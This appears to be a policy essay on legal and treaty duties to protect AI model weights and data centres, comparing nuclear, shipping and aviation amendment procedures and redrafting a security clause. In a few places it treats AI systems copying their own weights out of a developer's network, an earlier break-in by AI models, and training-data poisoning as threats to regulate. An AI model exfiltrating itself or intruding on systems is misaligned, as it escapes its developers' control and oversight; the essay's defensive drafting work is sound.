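Rival countries share an interest in keeping dangerous model weights away from terrorists, even if they don't trust each other. If a terrorist group stole the weights of a Chinese model that was good at designing pathogens, Americans would be in danger too, and they have no way to secure a server in Hangzhou. A country can use domestic law to protect itself from careless developers at home, but it needs an agreement with other countries to do much about those abroad.

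The leading powers also have a selfish reason to keep weights from third countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. A third country could save much of that time by stealing finished weights, so any agreement between the United States and China to slow down would depend on both guarding the weights they already had.

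The United States has helped a rival with its security before. From 1991 it paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet states under the Nunn–Lugar programme. A related centre gave former weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge. But Russia was no longer an active enemy and needed the money, whereas China doesn't and would probably regard American engineers in its data centres as spies.

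The main reason for a state to refuse this duty is that measures that stop a criminal gang also hinder a rival's intelligence service. A government that expects to gain from stealing weights therefore has little interest in better security abroad, and the country that is behind has more to steal. China might also see the duty as a way to preserve an American lead, particularly as several leading Chinese developers publish their weights and would have less to protect. A state that wants to keep the option of sabotaging a rival's project also has reason to prefer that the project be poorly defended.

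Each side would also worry that the other might promise to suppress theft by criminals while secretly paying them as proxies, which would be hard to prove. Even honest cooperation has risks, because governments that compare security methods learn something about how to defeat each other's defenses.

The best prospect is probably a duty to defend only against attackers at about RAND's OC3, meaning organised criminals, terrorists and ordinary insiders. Leading intelligence services could still get past such defences some of the time, so neither government would give up much espionage. That is a fairly cynical basis for an agreement, and other arrangements would have to deal with the most capable thieves. But the duty would cover the attackers both sides fear, and each government could inspect its own companies without admitting the other's officials.

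Such a duty would also need less checking than a limit on training, because a state whose developers leave their weights unguarded is likely to be among the first to suffer, while a state that secretly trains a banned model hopes to gain from it. This reasoning is weakest for a country that mainly hosts other people's models. It could attract business with cheap, poorly guarded data centres while the owners abroad bore most of the loss from any breach, so the owners' governments would have good reason to insist on seeing the audits.

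## How can an obligation be extended to a new threat?

A treaty or law that starts with a narrow duty, such as protecting model weights from criminals, needs a way to add other threats later. Existing instruments and proposals offer six main ways to do this, which differ mainly in who must agree to a change.

| Route | Who proposes | Who decides | Whom it binds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment (nuclear convention) | Any member | Two thirds of members adopt it, then two thirds ratify it | Members that ratify | Nearly 11 years |
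| Tacit acceptance (ship and aviation security) | Governments or an international body | A two-thirds vote, after which silence counts as consent | All members except those that opt out | 7 months to over 3 years |
| Revised guidance (IAEA recommendations) | The agency and its members | The same | Nobody directly | About 15 years since the last edition |
| Duty tied to the current threat | A national authority | The same | Duty holders in that country | Possibly at once |
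| Delegated or administrative update (EU and California) | The Commission; a state department | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects; the California legislature | Covered developers | Months or longer |
| Emergency change (MIRI's draft treaty) | The agency's head | The agency's head, then its council | All members | Immediate, for 30 days |

### Formal amendment

Article 20 of the *1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Centre for International Law, 1979) lets any member propose an amendment. A majority of members must then ask for a conference, two thirds of all members must adopt the text, and two thirds must ratify it. The amendment then binds only the members that ratify it.

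The 2005 amendment, which added sabotage and nuclear facilities, moved slowly before and after its adoption. The IAEA circulated the proposal in July 2004, but a majority did not ask for a conference until February 2005. The conference lasted five days. Ratification then took more than a decade, until Nicaragua became the 102nd state to accept the amendment in April 2016 (World Nuclear News, *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*, 2016).

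The number of ratifications needed seems to have risen while the amendment was awaiting ratification. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amendment to the Convention on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2008) gave the number as 87, two thirds of the members at the time of adoption, and counted only 17 ratifications after three years. The IAEA (2016) used two thirds of the current membership, or 102 of 152 states. Under the IAEA's method, every state that joined the convention without accepting the amendment delayed it further.

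IMO had the same trouble with its early treaties. It points out that amending a widely ratified treaty usually took more acceptances than bringing it into force. The nuclear convention needed only 21 ratifications to take effect.

A country can be slow to ratify an amendment it supports. The United States supported the nuclear amendment but had to legislate for some new crimes before it could ratify. Congress didn't pass that legislation until 2015.

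There is a good argument for requiring this much consent when a treaty creates crimes or obliges a state to guard a new kind of site, but it is harder to justify for technical details. The nuclear convention's annexes are "an integral part" of it, so they are amended by the same procedure as the articles. One change adopted in 2005 rewrote a footnote's radiation limit of 100 rads an hour as 1 gray an hour, which is the same dose in a newer unit. That change also did not take effect until 2016.

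### Tacit acceptance

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) has a faster procedure for amending most of its annex, described in IMO's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life* (2004). Governments adopt a change by a two-thirds vote. It then counts as accepted after two years, or another period of at least one year, unless objections come from more than a third of the governments or from governments whose merchant fleets make up at least half the world's tonnage. Two thirds of governments must still expressly accept changes to the main articles and the annex's first chapter.

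After the attacks of September 2001, governments used tacit acceptance to add a chapter on security to the SOLAS Convention and make part of the new International Ship and Port Facility Security (ISPS) Code compulsory. According to IMO's *Conference resolution 1 and related amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2002), a conference adopted the changes in December 2002 and set them to take effect in July 2004, less than 19 months later.

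SOLAS had mainly concerned ships, but the new chapter also covered port facilities. A comparable change for AI would add data centres to a duty that had covered only weights. The new chapter bound even governments that had never ratified it, which shows how much a treaty can be widened by changing its annex.

A government that objects in time isn't bound by the amendment. But other governments needn't recognise its ships' certificates on matters the amendment covers, which could make it harder for its ships to use foreign ports. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, or longer if the vote allowed it, without losing recognition of its certificates.

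Compliance took longer than changing the law. MarineLink (2004) reported that more than 86 per cent of ships but only 69 per cent of port facilities had approved security plans on the day the rules took effect. Those figures came from governments, and an approved plan doesn't prove that a port has trained its guards.

Tacit acceptance isn't always quick either. The one amendment listed in IMO's *International Code for the Security of Ships and of Port Facilities* (2002) was adopted in 2005 and took effect in January 2009.

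Aviation has a similar system in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, which sets security standards for airports and airlines. ICAO's Council, made up of a few dozen member states, adopts changes by a two-thirds vote. The changes take effect after at least three months unless a majority of all member states disapprove. In December 2001 the Council extended the annex to domestic flights, starting in July 2002. It later made protection of critical computer systems a binding standard without a new treaty.

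A state that can't comply with an Annex 17 standard may notify ICAO of the difference, so the Council can't force every airport to meet it. Tacit acceptance also carries the risk that a government stays silent only because nobody there read the proposal. A small government may miss the deadline to object, and its parliament may never debate a duty that now binds the country. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by requiring governments to acknowledge a proposed change, while still letting the change take effect if they don't object.

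### Revised guidance

Guidance can cover a threat before a treaty does. The 1999 edition of the IAEA's recommendations had a chapter on sabotage, 17 years before the amended convention took effect. But guidance also goes out of date. The current edition is from 2011, and NTI cites attempted drone attacks on nuclear facilities in several regions and a 2019 cyberattack on India's Kudankulam power station as signs of how much the threat has changed since. NTI wants detailed methods kept in lower-level guides, which the IAEA can revise faster.

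Groups of governments can also act before the next edition. At the nuclear security summits between 2010 and 2016, some states made joint pledges that later became IAEA circulars. More than 20 pledged not to use highly enriched uranium in new civilian facilities, and two have since eliminated their stocks. The 2011 recommendations contain no explicit guidance on doing so. A group of countries could similarly promise to protect data centres against sabotage before persuading others to accept this as a duty.

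Guidance can later become binding. The ISPS Code has a compulsory Part A and an advisory Part B, which companies must take into account when they comply with Part A. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee can revise Part B under its own rules. The Council of the EU notes that European law made some of Part B mandatory.

Voluntary codes can also serve as a trial. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says that a voluntary code for remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships took effect in July 2026 so that governments could test it first. The mandatory version is expected in January 2032, according to Lloyd's Register's *MSC 111 summary report*. A trial that long might suit ships, which last for decades, but it would be too long for AI controls that new attack methods could defeat in months.

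An AI law could require developers to follow each new edition of a technical standard, such as RAND's controls for SL3. That would make updates quick but let a private organisation change the law. Some American state courts have rejected statutes that automatically adopted a private body's future standards. A regulator could avoid this problem by reviewing each edition and formally adopting it.

### A duty tied to the current threat

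The amended nuclear convention ties protection to each state's current evaluation of the threat, so the duty can widen, or shrink when a threat recedes, without anyone changing the text.

The shipping rules do something similar with three security levels. Governments set the level for ships and ports and update it as circumstances change. A ship entering a foreign port must meet the port's level if that is higher than its own. The highest level should last only as long as an incident or identified threat, according to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions on Maritime Security*.

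SOLAS also defines a security incident broadly, as any suspicious act or circumstance that threatens a ship, a port facility or the activity between them. Threats from drones and hackers therefore fit the definition without an amendment. The ISPS Code expressly requires ships and ports to consider computer systems and networks.

Yet governments still see a need for more specific rules. An open definition can bring a new threat within a duty, but a port operator still has to know what to do about it. IMO's *MSC 110th session* reports that its safety committee endorsed developing a voluntary cybersecurity code. Maritime Professional's *IMO Facilitation Committee Approves Digitalization Strategy* reports that governments also approved changes to another shipping treaty's annex that would require them to protect the online systems ships use for port formalities. In 2026 the United States proposed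 further security measures under the ISPS Code to deal with evolving threats, according to IAPH's *Cyber guidelines and security measures on MSC agenda* (2026).

A regulator might conclude that AI models can now copy their own weights out of a developer's network. A developer required to protect against current threats would then have to prepare for this one, even if the legislature had considered only human thieves.

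The weakness of tying the duty to a threat assessment is that the assessor can expand or shrink the duty. A government may assume a weak attacker to save its AI industry money, or exaggerate the danger and keep its evidence secret to gain more control over developers. Developers would have something to challenge if the regulator had to publish a general assessment and show them the confidential parts that affect them.

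### Updates by officials

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change some of the Act's details, such as the computing threshold for systemic risk, through delegated acts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to object and can extend that by another three. Either can block the change or withdraw the Commission's power to make such changes.

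These powers mainly affect which models have to be secure. They don't let the Commission rewrite the security duty in Article 55, but it has little need to, because the article doesn't specify any particular act or attacker. The detailed measures are in the Code of Practice. Under the Act, the AI Office must encourage and help with the Code's review and adaptation, especially as technical standards emerge.

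A revised Code could, for instance, add backups in another region to its security measures. Because signing is voluntary, this would bind only developers that accepted the revision. Others could use different measures but would find it harder to argue that having no backup was "adequate". The Commission can also formally approve a code for general use in the EU. This is quicker than amending the law, but it lets officials decide much of what an open duty means.

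California's SB 53 leaves more of the decision with the legislature. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must annually review the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, and recommend any changes. Those changes take effect only if the legislature passes them. The department might find that smaller training runs now produce dangerous models. But the review isn't designed to assess whether the law should cover data centres or insider misuse, so a gap in the list of acts could remain year after year.

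The treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website has the fastest procedure. The head of a new international agency could act immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but could change only the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that governments must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. A change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's Executive Council approved it.

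The council would first seek consensus, then vote if it had none after 24 hours. It would have 15 members and a quorum of ten, so six votes could be enough. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. By comparison, an amendment to the treaty's main text would need the support of a third of members to be considered. It would then pass only if every member accepted it or, if the council recommended it, if no member rejected it within 90 days.

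Thirty days is long enough to close an obvious loophole, but a change could disrupt work that was lawful the day before. If the official lowered the training limit, a developer might have to stop a run that had already cost millions. The draft doesn't say whether the official could reimpose a change the council hadn't approved. A final text should forbid that, because repeated use could make a temporary power permanent.

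The emergency power only moves limits that members have already accepted in principle, so it couldn't create a duty to guard data centres against sabotage. An AI security law could use a similar power to make developers disconnect a vulnerable system or stop using a compromised tool. It would be of little use for measures that take years to build, such as shielded buildings or reserve power.

### Lists and open wording

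A law written in broad terms may need fewer amendments to cover new threats. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied a decades-old ban on "unfair" business practices to poor computer security. After hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham three times, the company argued that it had no fair warning of what security the ban required. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015.

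Three years later another appeals court was stricter. It held that an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, couldn't be enforced because it required a "reasonable" security programme without telling the company what to do. The two rulings are compatible, because broad words may be enough to bring a type of conduct within the law, while a regulator that threatens penalties may still have to explain what compliance involves.

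The larger objection to broad wording is that it can extend an obligation beyond what the parties agreed to. A legislature that votes for "adequate" security may have criminals in mind, and a regulator may later read the word to require protection against foreign intelligence services. The developer's costs could rise enormously without another vote. Similarly, a government that signs a broadly worded treaty might find that it has promised to regulate an industry it never meant to include.

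Lists avoid these problems because everyone can read what they cover. But a list can become obsolete even if everyone complies with it. A drafter who wrote "theft by employees, criminals and foreign agents" a few years ago would have left out a model that copies its own weights.

An intermediate solution is to list examples and say that the list isn't exhaustive. Annex 17 does this in its definition of unlawful interference with aviation, which introduces its list with "including but not limited to". Without such words, courts often assume that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind. "Theft, copying or other unauthorised acts" might therefore not cover arson.

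It seems best for AI security obligations to specify the assets and the duty holder but leave the attacker and the method open, since those change quickly. A developer can know which files it must protect without knowing who may attack next year. The obligations should cover a few acts, such as copying and alteration, that are broad enough to last. The required security measures need much more detail, and that detail should be easy to replace.

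### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. This limits the damage from a mistaken or outdated rule and requires officials to obtain fresh consent to keep it. But the rule may expire while the threat continues.

An American programme required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists, including those who might steal chemicals or sabotage a plant. Its legal authority expired in July 2023 after one senator blocked a quick vote to renew it, so officials could no longer enforce the standards or make the plants accept inspections. An AI law would be safer if its core duties were permanent and sunset clauses applied only to emergency additions, such as the thirty-day changes in MIRI's draft.

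A review clause leaves the rule in force and requires someone to reconsider it. The original nuclear convention called for a review conference five years after it took effect, and further ones if a majority of members asked. The first, in 1992, led to no amendment, even though the convention didn't yet require states to protect nuclear facilities. MIRI's draft would require a conference every three years. Governments that met more often would notice problems sooner, but they might still not agree on a solution.

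A review works better if it must cover specific questions and someone has to respond to its findings. An AI regulator could report each year on attacks that fell outside the duty, near misses involving AI systems, and measures that no longer work. The legislature would then have to vote on any recommended extension within a set time, so it could reject the recommendation but not ignore it.

### The clause redrafted

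The clause in the first section read "the developer shall protect model weights against theft by outsiders". Adding words one at a time would eventually cover its main gaps but produce a long list of threats. The version below instead uses a few broad acts and puts the details in an annex.

> 1. Anyone who knowingly develops, stores or runs a listed model, or operates a listed data centre, must take the measures in the Annex to protect the listed assets under their control against unauthorised copying, removal, alteration, disruption or use, by any person or automated system and by any means.
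>
> 2. An act is authorised only if it stays within the terms and purpose of an approval given under the Annex. No one may approve their own act.
>
> 3. The regulator may list a model, data centre or related asset only if an act described in paragraph 1 could endanger life or cause serious economic damage. It may list a model before training begins.
>
> 4. Once the developer lawfully publishes a model's weights, the duty to prevent their copying ends, and the rest of paragraph 1 applies only to parties that the regulator names.
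>
> 5. Paragraph 1 does not require anyone to defeat an OC5 attacker or to repel a state's armed forces. The parties it binds must carry out the recovery measures in the Annex whatever caused the loss.

Each phrase deals with a particular problem:

- "Knowingly develops, stores or runs" covers companies that host other people's models, as Fireworks AI does. It spares a cloud company that doesn't know a customer has uploaded a stolen file.
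- "Listed" tells duty holders in advance what they must protect. The regulator can list weights, training data, code, standing instructions and chips. It can also list internal documents about training methods, but the clause doesn't try to control what researchers remember.
- "Take the measures" sets a standard of conduct. A developer that followed the Annex wouldn't be in breach just because a thief succeeded.
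- "Under their control" means that a developer needn't guard a rented building, and a data-centre operator needn't test a customer's model for hidden behaviour.
- "Copying" covers theft that leaves the original in place, and "removal" covers stolen chips.
- "Alteration" covers tampering and deletion. "Disruption" covers damage to a data centre, and also a cyberattack that stops it without damaging anything.
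- "Use" covers insider misuse and stolen computing time. It also covers customers who distill a model in breach of its terms, so the Annex should require checks for bulk extraction without expecting a developer to stop every case.
- "Any person or automated system" removes the distinction between insiders and outsiders and avoids deciding whether an AI system is a person. "By any means" covers new methods.
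- "Terms and purpose" answers the employee who says that he had permission to use the model. Routine work would have standing approvals, so engineers wouldn't need a signature for every task.
- "No one may approve their own act" applies to chief executives too. The Annex would say which decisions need the board's consent or notice to the regulator.
- "Before training begins" covers copies saved partway through training, and training data that someone poisons before the developer collects it, if the Annex requires screening.
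- "OC5" is shorthand here. A statute would need its own description of the attacker.

The six events from the first section now fall within the clause.

| Event | Words that cover it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies the weights | "Copying" | How strong the measures must be |
| An employee copies the weights | "Any person" | Which transfers need a second person's approval |
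| An outsider alters the weights | "Alteration" | How to check for changes made during training |
| Attackers physically damage a data centre | "Operates a listed data centre"; "disruption" | Whether the attackers were armed forces; recovery duties apply either way |
| An authorised employee uses an unreleased model for fraud | "Use"; "terms and purpose" | How closely to monitor staff |
| An AI system copies its own weights out | "Automated system"; "copying" | Whether the system's permissions were too broad |

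The clause still doesn't clearly cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The models arguably made unauthorised use of OpenAI's computing power, but the separate containment duty discussed earlier would cover the break-in more clearly.

### What could go in the annex

All the additions that extended the clause to the other five events belong in the main text, because each creates a new duty or binds a new party. Covering disruption as well as copying makes somebody responsible for securing a building. Including insider misuse leads to closer monitoring of employees, and binding data-centre operators imposes costs on companies that the original clause did not cover. A legislature should vote on these changes, and treaty members should accept them expressly.

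The Annex can hold the list of models and data centres, the detailed description of the attacker, the protective and recovery measures, and the rules on who may approve what. A regulator could then replace an encryption method or require a new test for tampering without returning to the legislature. The regulator could also list a newly dangerous model if it met the harm test in paragraph 3.

Even so, changes to the Annex could become very expensive. If the Annex at first required protection against OC3, a regulator could raise that to OC4 but not to OC5, because paragraph 5 sets the limit at OC4. A cautious legislature could instead set the limit at OC3 and vote separately on anything higher. It could also require public consultation and a cost estimate before any large change.

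Copying the European veto would be difficult in the United States. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has had to pass a law to overturn an agency's rule, so one house can't do it alone. If Congress wanted a firmer check, it could require its approval before costly changes take effect, though this would delay them.

A treaty could let its Annex be amended by tacit acceptance, on the SOLAS model. A government that objected to an amendment wouldn't be bound by it, but other members could refuse to let their developers send weights to its data centres, much as governments may refuse to recognise an objector's ship certificates. The treaty would have to provide for this procedure from the start. If its annexes had to be amended in the same way as its articles, as in the nuclear convention, even a change of encryption method could wait years for ratification.
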